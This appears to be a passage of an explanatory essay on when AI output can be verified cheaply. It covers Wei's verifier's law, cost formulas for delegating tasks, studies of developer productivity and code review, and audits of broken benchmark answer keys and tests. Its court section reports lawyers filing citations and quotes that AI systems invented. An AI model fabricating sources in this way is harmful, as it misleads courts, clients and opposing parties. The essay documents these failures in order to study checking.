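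The same is true of software security, where one successful break-in proves that a program has a hole, but proving that it has none means ruling out every possible attack. This is a problem for one of Wei's own examples. He says that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can quickly check that photos upload, but it takes much longer to find out whether strangers can read private messages, or whether the site will stay up when millions of people use it at once.

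### Do language models check better than they produce?

A second model is often the cheapest checker available. *LLM’s Verification Problem* calls using one circular when checking is almost as hard as solving, because it is then unclear why anyone should trust the second model more than the first. Researchers can measure whether models check answers better than they produce them.

The widest gap comes from the round-trip problem. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on maps that each had at least one round trip. For every map, the training data paired an order of towns that formed a round trip with one that didn't. On new maps, the trained model scored the right order above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. When the researchers asked it to produce round trips, it got none right, even for the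 maps it had trained on.

The way the model scores an answer explains how this is possible. The score measures how much training has changed the probability of the answer:

score = *β* ln(probability after training / probability before training),

where *β* is a fixed positive number. Suppose the model starts with one chance in a trillion of writing a particular correct round trip, and training makes this a thousand times more likely. With *β* = 1 the score is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, well above that of a wrong order whose probability hasn't changed. But the model still has only one chance in a billion of writing that answer. Razin and colleagues prove the general version, that a model can become a perfect checker in this sense while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor.

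The test was fairly easy, though. The model always compared a right order with a wrong one, so guessing would have scored 50%. A wrong order might also break the rules in several places, and noticing one would then be enough. Someone who receives a single proposed round trip needs to know whether it is right, which is harder than judging which of two is better.

The gap between checking and doing is smaller for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on reworded versions of 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They regularly tested whether each model could supply the answer and whether it could tell a right answer from a wrong one. All the models learned to check answers before they learned to supply them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost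 the ability to supply answers faster than they lost the ability to check them.

Davidson and colleagues then changed some of the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answers when asked a question, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted both the new and old ones. A person who asks such a model to check an outdated fact may therefore be told it is correct, even though the model would have given the current answer if asked directly.

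They also tested commercial models on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right final score about 50% of the time. When checking a given score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time, an average of 84%. Guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the scores, so the 50% and 84% aren't directly comparable. If you rescale the 84% so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 100, it becomes 68%, which is still better than 50%.

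Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if GPT 5.4 checks both claims, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither. The figures come from multiplying the two rates together, which assumes that a mistake about one claim doesn't make a mistake about the other more likely. Such a check would be useful for a bet between friends, but looking up the recorded score is quick and much more reliable.

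*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines mathematical proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, and human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked a step wrong if it was false, lacked sufficient support or relied on an earlier mistake, and 58% of the steps passed. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right.

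The researchers had 29 models check the same steps. GPT-5 did best, averaging 86.5% over right and wrong steps. The weaker models erred mostly by accepting nearly every step. The two averages published for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the right steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures are about 97% and 44%. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two expressions were always equal but had shown it only at a single point, and another model accepted the step.

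Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions check their own work. For nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers conclude, with some optimism, that checkers may not need to be as strong as the models they check.

That comparison is easier to pass than it looks. A model that accepted all of its own steps without checking them would judge as many correctly as it had written correctly. To do better, it only needs to reject more wrong steps than right ones. The other results point the other way. Models that were good at solving hard problems tended to be good at checking too, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. These models date from 2025, and newer ones will have higher scores. Still, the high rate of false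 passes is a reason to find out how many wrong answers a model catches before relying on it as a checker.

Asking a different company's model does not fully solve the problem either. Davidson and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models on stock-market closing prices. Both families were right more than 90% of the time, but even on this task they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

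### Verifier's law

Wei goes from these differences between tasks to a prediction about progress. He calls it *verifier's law*: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The method he has in mind is reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to high rewards. Something has to give out the rewards, and a cheap check can do it millions of times. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

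1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions from worse to better.

Ordinary cube roots meet all five conditions, because the distance between a guess's cube and the target shows how far off the guess is. Cube roots modulo a 617-digit number meet only the first four, because a wrong guess gives no hint of whether the right number is near. Wei points out that most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, also fail the fifth condition, and that developers can get round this by averaging passes and failures over many problems. This works only if some attempts pass, because otherwise the average is zero and training has no successful attempts to reinforce.

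Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score well. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Anyone can measure whether they fit, and a smaller outer hexagon is a better answer. Researchers normally worry that a system has learned only the problems it trained on, but Wei notes that in this case they only want that one problem solved.

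Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar claim in November 2025 (quoted in Willison 2025, a programmer's blog). He considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI will do well, because it determines how far an AI can "practice" a task. The practice setting has to be *resettable*, so the AI can start again; *efficient*, so it can make many attempts; and *rewardable*, so an automatic process can score each one.

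The two lists overlap a good deal, but each has a condition the other lacks. Karpathy adds that the task must be resettable, which rules out tasks such as negotiating a real merger, where the result may be clear but nobody gets a second attempt. Wei's fourth condition, that the check should follow real quality, is missing from Karpathy's three. Without it, practice can improve a system's results on the check without improving the quality of its work.

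You can catch AI's mistakes on checkable tasks. If Wei and Karpathy are right, AI also makes fewer mistakes on these tasks, which is a second reason to choose them.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports them. According to Pandit and colleagues, reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers drove the progress of open models in mathematics, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. GPT-5 Pro scored at least 96.5% on the 2024 papers of AIME, an American competition where every answer is a whole number that a program can compare with a key. On the olympiad problems in *Hard2Verify*, where most solutions were proofs that needed an expert to mark them, more than 40% of the steps failed. This fits the law, although olympiad problems are also harder. By April 2026, *LLM's Verification Problem* described tremendous progress on tasks that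 are easy to check, where an AI can keep trying until something passes.

AI also soon improved at writing mathematical proofs, which take more work to check. In the summer of 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where human experts graded the proofs step by step. The companies haven't published how they trained these systems. They may have found good automatic graders for proofs, or the systems' skill at problems with checkable answers may have carried over.

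Easy checking didn't guarantee success either. Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers are all on record and about equally easy to look up, but the models that Davidson and colleagues tested did best on the prices and worst on the lottery numbers. The researchers attribute the difference to how much people write about each. This doesn't contradict Wei, since he is talking about what developers *could* train a model to do, and few of them would bother with old lottery numbers. But it means a user can't tell how good a model is at a task from how easy the answers are to check.

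In June 2026 the blog Computational Complexity reported that its author could not get an AI to produce a complete proof in Lean that P is "closed under complement". The fact is trivial, because a computer that can answer a yes-or-no question quickly can answer the opposite question quickly by swapping yes and no. A finished Lean proof is also very easy to check. He said the difficulty is that the theory of computation is very messy to state formally, which someone has to do before Lean can check a proof.

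The law is also hard to refute as Wei states it. If AI fails at an easily checked task, such as taking cube roots modulo a 617-digit number, a defender of the law can always say that the task wasn't possible to solve. As evidence, Wei notes that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of these are easy to check. But he also says that benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, so they would be missing from this evidence whether or not AI was bad at them. A better test would compare tasks of similar difficulty that differ in how easy they are to check, and track AI's performance on them over several years.

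Settling this matters little when you're choosing which tasks to give an AI. If a task's answers are easy to check, you can give the AI twenty examples, check all its answers, and see how good it is.

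## Deciding whether to hand a task over

Suppose you give an AI 20 typical tasks and it gets 14 right. Before you give it the rest, you need to know how long it takes you to do a task yourself, to ask the AI, and to check its answer.

### Comparing the costs

Call the cost of doing the task yourself *h*, the cost of asking the AI *c*, the cost of checking its answer *v*, and the chance that the answer is right *p*. Assume for now that the check never makes a mistake, and that you do the task yourself whenever the AI's answer fails. You always pay for asking and checking, and with probability 1 − *p* you pay *h* as well. The expected cost of handing the task over is therefore

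*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

Doing the task yourself costs *h*, so handing it over is cheaper when

*c* + *v* < *ph*.

Say the task takes you 60 minutes and asking takes 2, with *p* = 0.7 from the twenty trials. If a check takes 5 minutes, handing the task over takes 2 + 5 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 minutes of your time on average and saves you 35. If a check takes 45 minutes, the average is 65 minutes, 5 more than doing the work yourself. *LLM's Verification Problem* would still count that task as easy to check, because 45 minutes is less than 60. But handing it over saves time here only if the check takes less than 40 minutes.

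The AI was right in fourteen of twenty trials, but with so small a sample, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. With a 5-minute check, this uncertainty hardly matters, because handing the task over saves time on average as long as the AI is right more than 12% of the time. With a 30-minute check, the AI has to be right more than 53% of the time, and twenty trials are too few to show whether it is.

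When an answer fails, you can also ask again instead of doing the task yourself. If every attempt has the same independent chance of being right, you need 1/*p* attempts on average, which take (*c* + *v*)/*p* in total. That is 10 minutes with the 5-minute check and 67 with the 45-minute check. This total is less than *h* in the same cases as before, since (*c* + *v*)/*p* < *h* is the same inequality rearranged. Retrying therefore increases whatever time you save or lose by handing the task over. In practice the attempts are rarely independent, and an AI that got a question wrong once is more likely than usual to get it wrong again.

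The formula also assumes that you would otherwise have done the task yourself. If the result is worth only 15 minutes to you, you would have skipped the task, so handing it over is worthwhile when *c* + *v* is less than *p* × 15. With the 5-minute check, that still holds (7 is less than 10.5), but you gain 3.5 minutes instead of 35.

When people estimate how much AI saves them, they often overlook that they would not have done some of the tasks without it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. At the median, they reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. METR had expected a gap like this because people use AI for things they would not have bothered with before, such as a researcher quickly building an interactive dashboard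 that isn't very important to the project.

### What a missed error costs

Real checks miss things. Suppose yours misses one wrong answer in ten, and each one that gets through costs you *L*. Out of 100 tasks the AI gets 30 wrong. You catch 27 of these and redo them, and 3 get through. With the 5-minute check, the average cost per task is

2 + 5 + 0.27 × 60 + 0.03 × *L* = 23.2 + 0.03*L*.

If you lose 600 minutes, or ten hours, to a missed error, the expected total is 41.2 minutes and you still save time. If you lose 1,800 minutes, the expected total is 77.2 minutes, and you would do better to keep the task. The checking time and the AI's accuracy are the same in both cases. You break even when a missed error loses you a little over 20 hours.

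*Automation and Validation* contrasts two extremes: a recommendation engine, where a bad suggestion slightly lowers the chance of a sale, and an aircraft's collision avoidance system, where an occasional error could be catastrophic.

When errors are harmless enough, you can skip the check. Write *m* for the share of wrong answers that the check misses. Without a check, the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *p*)*L*, and comparing this with the cost above shows that checking pays only when

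*v* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)(*L* − *h*).

In the example, the 5-minute check is worth making only if a wrong answer wastes more than about 79 minutes. If it wastes only 20, using every answer unchecked loses 8 minutes per task on average, while checking and redoing takes 23.8, because you would spend an hour redoing work to avoid losing 20 minutes. The threshold rises as the AI improves. If it were right 99% of the time, the same check would be worth making only if a wrong answer wasted more than about ten hours.

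The comparison so far assumes that you never make a mistake. Suppose instead that you would get the task wrong 5% of the time without noticing, and that each error loses 1,800 minutes. Doing the task yourself then takes 60 + 0.05 × 1,800 = 150 minutes on average. Handing it over takes 77.2 minutes plus another 24.3 for the mistakes you make when you redo the AI's failures, or 101.5 in total. Handing it over takes less time on average once your own error rate is above about 1.3%. Errors that lose a lot of time are therefore a reason to keep a task only if you would let fewer of them through than the AI and the check do together.

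### Experts reviewing AI's work

OpenAI's researchers applied the same formula to office work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their actual work. For 220 of these, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's work with a person's, without labels showing which was which. A task took an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a result took 109 minutes.

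They counted the AI's result as good enough only if the expert preferred it to the human one. The table gives the speed-up over an expert working alone, so a figure below 1 means using the AI was slower.

| Model | Preferred to the human's work | Speed-up with no review | Speed-up with one try, review, then redo | Speed-up with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
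| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per task, while the expert needed 404, about 90 times as long. But the expert also has to spend 109 minutes reviewing GPT-5's work and redo the task 61% of the time, so the average total is about 360 minutes, a saving of 44. To break even, a model needs a win rate of about 28%, meaning that share of its answers don't have to be redone. GPT-4o falls well short of that, so trying it repeatedly takes even longer.

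These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones should win more often. But review time limits the gain. Even if the AI's work won every time, an expert who still spent 109 minutes reviewing it would be only about 3.6 times as fast as before.

The speed-up also depends heavily on how good the work has to be. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losses, the experts most often judged the work acceptable but not as good as the human's. They rated only about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic. If a reviewer redid only those, the speed-up would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12.

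However, the calculation leaves out *L*, as the researchers point out. Experts rated about 3% of the losses as catastrophic, or just under 2% of all tasks. If a reviewer missed a tenth of those, the average saving of 44 minutes would vanish once each missed mistake cost roughly $21,000, which is about 400 hours of an expert's time at the wages the researchers used. Their examples include a wrong diagnosis and a recommendation to commit fraud, either of which could easily cost more.

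The estimate of how long asking takes is probably too low as well. Patwardhan and colleagues counted only the time the AI ran, not the time somebody spent writing a full description of each task and gathering the files. When they cut the descriptions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse. The AI won most often on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and less often as tasks got longer, so long tasks don't necessarily offer the biggest savings.

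Finally, the review times come from graders who had a person's finished work to compare with the AI's. Somebody deciding whether to use an AI's report wouldn't have that.

### Developers against the clock

GDPval combines separately measured times in a formula, whereas METR timed people while they worked. In METR's study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers then decided at random for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took about two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

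In a 2025 METR study, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

The conditions were bad for handing work over. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they could do the work themselves with little effort. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the AI lacked a good deal of knowledge that nobody had written down, so its chance of being right was low. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to the code they did accept. They spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, that meant about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 of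 waiting, on top of the time spent writing requests. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

For someone using the cost formula, the wrong estimates may matter more than the slowdown. The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long those tasks took (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it), but they misjudged the difference AI made. So you can probably trust your sense of which tasks are long, but finding out how much time AI saves you requires timing yourself with and without it.

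METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, starting in August 2025. Its February update (METR, 2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, in case the random draw forbade using AI. Others refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks where using AI saves the most time. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early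 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

Self-reports are not a reliable measure of how much AI helps. Seven people in METR's survey claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls in October 2026 that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which had examined the company's data for more than two months, estimated that the company's overall progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, and possibly only 1.3 times as fast.

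### When somebody else has to check

In all these calculations, the person who asks the AI also checks the answer. In a company, a colleague often does the checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it goes in.

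The company went from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month to 44.3 in ten months. By then AI was writing about 90% of them. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of developers whose use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI increased output about 1.46 times. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Other companies may also gain less, since this one set no limits on AI spending.

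A colleague would have reviewed the code even if a person had written it, so only the extra checking counts against using AI. This was modest for a single pull request. Those written with AI drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance. The bigger problem was the total number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

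The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and roughly nine times as many pull requests as before went without human review. The share where a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%. But reviewers were no less careful than before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved about twice as many as before without commenting. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

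It isn't clear whether this did any harm. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes didn't follow AI-written changes unusually often. He and colleagues note that such measures miss undiscovered errors and code that will be hard to maintain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, cites data that suggest harm. The data cover 22,000 developers and come from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual output.

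Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, argues that wherever AI produces work and people check it, the work is bound to arrive faster than they can read it, and they will cut corners until they approve everything. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he concludes that AI should do the reviewing too.

The first half of his argument fits what happened at He's company, which also largely adopted his solution. But a company can also limit how much AI work it accepts. Someone with an hour a day for checking can review 12 answers at 5 minutes each, and the team can stop there or choose which further answers are harmless enough to use unchecked. Handing the review to another AI works well when a program can test the answer. Otherwise, the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the answer, and He and colleagues point out that researchers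 have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers.

A metric like the company's makes it harder to stop at 12, because the developer who hands over a change gets credit for a pull request and the reviewer's time isn't counted.

### Cheap checks that people skip

Reviewing code is slow, so it isn't surprising that overloaded people skip it. But looking up a court case takes only a minute or two with a legal database, and many lawyers have still cited cases that an AI made up. Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the list had 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By October 12, 2026, it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States,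 according to a blog post by the company Vaquill.

The total can only grow, but new cases may be getting rarer. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases with AI-generated errors fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. The list can't show what share of people fail to check, because it includes only those who were caught, and nobody knows how many others used AI and checked its citations properly. For scale, Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* cites 633,000 civil cases pending in US federal courts in 2025. Some of the people on the list had no lawyer and may not have known how to look up a case.

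The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who wrote a brief with Claude. After a law clerk found fabricated quotes in the first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotes that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

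The court said that he had believed the output was accurate. In the formula for when a check is worthwhile, the right-hand side is zero when *p* = 1, so even a one-minute check looks like a waste of time to someone who trusts the answer completely. Oddly, he still trusted it after the clerk's discovery.

It may also matter who is harmed by an error, because a lawyer who considers only his own losses will check less than everyone else would like. The fine was small, and Charlotin told the news agency AFP that lawyers caught this way sometimes still win their cases, though their credibility is "in tatters". Linda Kevins, a New York judge, has warned that fabricated citations waste the time and money of the opposing side and the court.

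Some citation checks take longer than others. Princeton CITP distinguishes cases that don't exist from citations that lead to a real case with a different name. A quick search catches the first kind of error, but to catch the second, the checker also has to compare the names. Catching an invented quote from a real decision requires opening the decision, and finding out whether the decision supports the argument requires reading it. For a brief with twenty citations, confirming that the cases exist takes 40 minutes at two minutes each, while reading the relevant parts takes five hours at 15 minutes each.

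Involving more people doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the answer either. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order from a federal judge in Mississippi. A law clerk had used an AI tool for the order, which cited an appeal decision that doesn't exist, misquoted the law in question and attributed statements to fictitious people. In October 2026 the appeals court assigned the case to another judge. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford writes that lawyers keep filing invented citations despite training courses, formal ethics opinions and court orders on the use of AI.

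The court cases and He's data show that you can't assume people will check an answer just because checking is quick or the rules require it. They don't show how much more people would check if it took less time, because neither compares otherwise similar people who needed different amounts of time to check.

### Questions to settle first

Before handing a task over, you should be able to answer four questions.

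- Who will check the answers? Name a person and work out how many checks fit into the time they have. If nobody has time set aside, assume that there will be no check and that every wrong answer will cost you *L*.
- What does that person need to know? Anyone can confirm that a court case exists, but it takes a lawyer to judge whether it supports the argument. If only an expert can do the check, use the expert's time and pay for *v*.
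- How long does a check take? Do several and time them, including the time it takes to write the request, because people are poor judges of what AI saves them. The next section describes ways to make a check faster and to find out how many errors it misses. For some open-ended work, there may be no usable check to time.
- What does a missed error cost, and who pays for it? A rough figure is enough if it is far from the break-even point. Include the losses of clients, colleagues and anyone else who relies on the answer, especially if the person deciding whether to check won't bear them.

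## Building a check, and how checks fail

Checking a cube root needs no preparation, because you can multiply it out and compare the result with the original number. For most tasks, somebody has to build the check first and can make mistakes, so an answer may fail because the check is wrong.

### Answer keys

An answer key is the quickest check to run, because a program can compare the AI's answer with the stored one in a fraction of a second. But somebody has to solve each problem before the key can cover it. A key is mainly useful for measuring how often an AI is right on one kind of task before you give it new problems of that kind.

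Even experts find it hard to write a correct answer key for difficult problems. More than 60 mathematicians worked on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. They chose large numbers or complicated objects as answers, so that a guess would have less than a 1% chance of being right. Other experts reviewed each problem. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample still found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

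According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected set came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

An error in the key mostly causes correct answers to be rejected. An incorrect answer passes only if it happens to match the key's mistake, which is unlikely when the answers are this complicated. The corrections raised the scores, and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the rankings stayed broadly similar. So the faulty key was still usable for comparing two AIs, but not for measuring how often either was right. If a third of the keys are wrong, a perfect system scores about 67%. You can catch many of these errors with little effort by checking the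 cases where the AI and the key disagree before you mark the AI wrong.

### Software tests

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected results. Passing shows that the program works on those inputs. Somebody has to choose the inputs and write down the expected results, but a computer can then repeat the test as often as you like.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks taken from real repairs to open-source programs. The AI gets a description of a fault and the program from before the repair. It doesn't see the tests used to check its own repair. Some of these tests fail until the fault is fixed, and others confirm that the rest of the program still works. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

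OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set even if the 362 tasks outside the audit are all sound.

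In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests required a new function called "get_annotation", which the task description didn't mention, so many valid repairs failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behavior that the description didn't include. In one of these tasks, a function for finding roots modulo a number, like the cube roots modulo 55 earlier, sometimes missed the root 0. The original programmer had fixed this fault together with two others. The description covered only the missing root, but the tests covered all three faults, so models that followed the description exactly often failed.

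The audit also found passes that were weak evidence of ability. The programs and their repairs are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the repairs or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. A test measures an AI's ability to do a task only if the AI hasn't already seen the solution.

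OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the advice. Engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while AI agents working with a researcher found 200. The engineers also more often noticed tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete repair could pass. They chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

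By then the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed at least a tenth of all tasks despite their being broken, because the two shares add up to 110.3%. A high score can therefore include false passes, and auditors who start from the failures will miss them.

To find out what the tests miss, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the SWE-bench Verified projects. The maintainers weren't told which changes came from an AI. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. This figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before.

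Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the fault or broke something else, which the tests should have caught. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't measure. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of these problems, and points out that the AI had one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

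METR found few false rejections. The maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests, and they would have accepted a failed change in only 1 of 27 tasks. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because the audit covered only tasks that a model kept failing, and because 27 tasks are too few to distinguish a 4% rate from a 16% rate.

### Consistency checks and sources

A consistency check tests whether the parts of an answer agree with each other, or with a law they must obey. *Automation and Validation* gives the examples of a transaction whose inputs must equal its outputs and a physical calculation that must conserve energy. Such checks take minutes to set up, and a program can run them on every answer. An answer that fails is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong, because two mistakes can cancel out, and a wrong figure can be used consistently throughout.

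Sometimes you can get much more than consistency by asking for a certificate. Suppose an AI plans a workshop's week. A table takes 2 hours of carpentry and 1 of painting, and a chair takes 1 hour of carpentry and 2 of painting. Each piece earns $30. The workshop has 40 hours for carpentry and 50 for painting. The AI proposes 10 tables and 20 chairs, which would earn $900.

You can easily confirm that the hours fit, since 2 × 10 + 20 = 40 and 10 + 2 × 20 = 50. But this doesn't show that no other plan earns more. For that, write *t* for the number of tables and *c* for the number of chairs, and add the two limits:

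(2*t* + *c*) + (*t* + 2*c*) ≤ 40 + 50, so 3*t* + 3*c* ≤ 90.

Multiplying by 10 gives 30*t* + 30*c* ≤ 900. The left side is what any plan earns, so no plan can beat $900. The certificate is the number 10, the multiplier for each limit. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* notes that some optimisation methods produce a certificate of this kind with their answer, even for problems that need a large computer to solve. But the certificate won't reveal an error in the problem's figures, for example if painting a chair really takes three hours.

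For claims about the world, you can ask for a source that you can open. This needs no setup, and opening the source shows that it exists, but finding out whether it supports the claim takes much longer, as the previous section described. People, like AIs, sometimes cite sources that don't support their claims. According to Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent*, New York University Press withdrew a 2025 book because its author had misread a passage in a court ruling as a quotation from the biochemist Michael Behe. The ruling was real, so a quick search for it would not have revealed the mistake, and somebody had to read the passage and work out who was speaking.

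### Random samples

If you can't afford to check every answer, you can check some of them at random. Suppose a share *e* of a large batch is wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* = 5% and *n* = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. So if 5% or more of the batch were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 59 would be less than 5%. With 58 answers the chance is 0.051, which is just too high. Statisticians say that 59 answers without an error support an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Supporting an error rate below 1% takes about 300 answers without an error, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. As a rule of thumb, *n* answers without an error support an error rate below roughly 3/*n*.

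At five minutes per answer, checking 59 answers takes about five hours and checking 300 takes 25 hours. To allow for one error in the sample and still support an error rate below 5%, you need to check 93 answers.

You can use the sample to estimate how many answers are wrong, but not to find out which ones. An error rate of 4% in a batch of 10,000 means 400 wrong answers. Sampling is therefore useful for deciding whether to rely on a batch when single errors do little harm, but it doesn't protect against a rare error that would be disastrous.

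The answers also have to be chosen at random from the batch you care about. If you check the first 59 pages of a long report, you learn little about the last hundred. The result also depends on the checker. Someone who overlooks half of all wrong answers can only support an error rate below 10% with 59 clean checks. The second reviews of FrontierMath covered a random sample and found errors in 5% of problems, while the later audit dealt with errors in 42%. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the set grew between the two and the later audit may have counted smaller faults. If they were comparable, the second reviews would have caught only about one error in eight.

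### Formal proofs

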